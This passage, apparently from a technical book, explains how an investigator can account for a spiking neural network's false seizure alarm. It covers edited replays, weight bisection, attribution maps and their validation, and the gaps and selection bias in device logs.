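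An auditor who can replay the network can explain why it signalled a seizure at 03:12 without knowing the role of each neuron. She can change the inputs or the weights and see what happens. Suppose replacing the burst on channel 6 with ordinary events lowers the "seizure" score from 52 to 18, and adding the burst to an ordinary window from another night raises the score there from 12 to 47. These results would show that the burst was necessary for the alarm and can cause a similar score on its own, which is enough to explain the alarm.

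She can test the weights in the same way. If learning changed 500 weights since the last night without the problem, she can restore half of them, repeat the replay, and continue with whichever half contains the cause. She would need about nine replays to find a single responsible weight. If the effect depends on weights in both halves, this search fails, and she has to test combinations.

Disabling one part at a time can still mislead her, as it could with the processor. Suppose two groups of neurons each recognise the burst, and either is enough to cause the alarm. Disabling either group alone doesn't stop the alarm, so both appear irrelevant until she disables them together.

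### Attribution maps

Attribution methods can narrow the search by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. One method, the spike activation map, gives high scores to neurons whose spikes are close together in time. Another, temporal spike attribution, works backwards from the decision through the spikes and weights.

*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) compares spike activation maps with temporal spike attribution on artificial data and on recordings from household sensors. Of the two, only temporal spike attribution separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. When the network misclassified one recording as "lunch", temporal spike attribution showed strong support from a cupboard sensor and slight evidence against "breakfast". One version of the method also scores silent parts of the input, which could matter for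 a seizure detector if a channel going quiet is a warning sign.

A convincing map may still be wrong about the network. An investigator can test it by replacing the events it scores highest with ordinary ones and repeating the replay. Replacing events is better than deleting them, because a gap may itself be unlike the signals the network was trained on. Suppose replacing the top 240 of the about 24,000 events in the 03:12 window lowers the "seizure" score from 52 to 20, while replacing a random 240 lowers it only to 51. The map has then found events that affect the score. If both replacements have the same effect, the map is useless for this decision, even if the method scored well on other networks.

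Each household map has its own color scale, set by the largest score in that map. A dark patch in one map may therefore represent a smaller effect than a pale patch in another. To compare the false alarm with a real seizure, the investigator has to put both maps on the same scale.

Attribution maps and edited replays can show that the network responded to the burst on channel 6, but not why it learned to treat such a burst as a seizure. The investigator needs the training data to find out why, and perhaps a new training run without the suspicious examples.

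### What the log leaves out

If the log stores neuron counts only when they leave their normal range, a missing entry can mean that the count was normal, that the monitor had stopped, or that the entry was lost. Even when the count was normal, there can have been a one-second burst, not visible in the count, that changed the decision.

Saved windows can also mislead because a trigger selected them. Suppose the device sent ten false commands in a month, and the burst on channel 6 appears in nine of those ten windows, which makes it look like the cause. The device also saved 720 windows at random times that month, and the burst appears in 36 of them, or 5%. The burst must have occurred in about 4,300 half-minutes of that month, and only about one in 480 led to a false command. The burst may still contribute to the false commands, but something else has to be present too. The investigator could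 not discover this without the random windows.

A spike log doesn't show membrane potentials that stayed below the threshold. In the six-step example from the start, a neuron that reaches 9 and one that stays at 0 look the same in the log, although the next small input would make only the first one fire. Some decisions don't depend on output spikes. Nguyen and colleagues define a controller that adds up each output neuron's membrane potential over one second and chooses the action with the highest total. It could change the stimulation without any output spikes, and a spike log wouldn't explain the command. Replay can recover those potentials on a digital chip, but not on an analog one.
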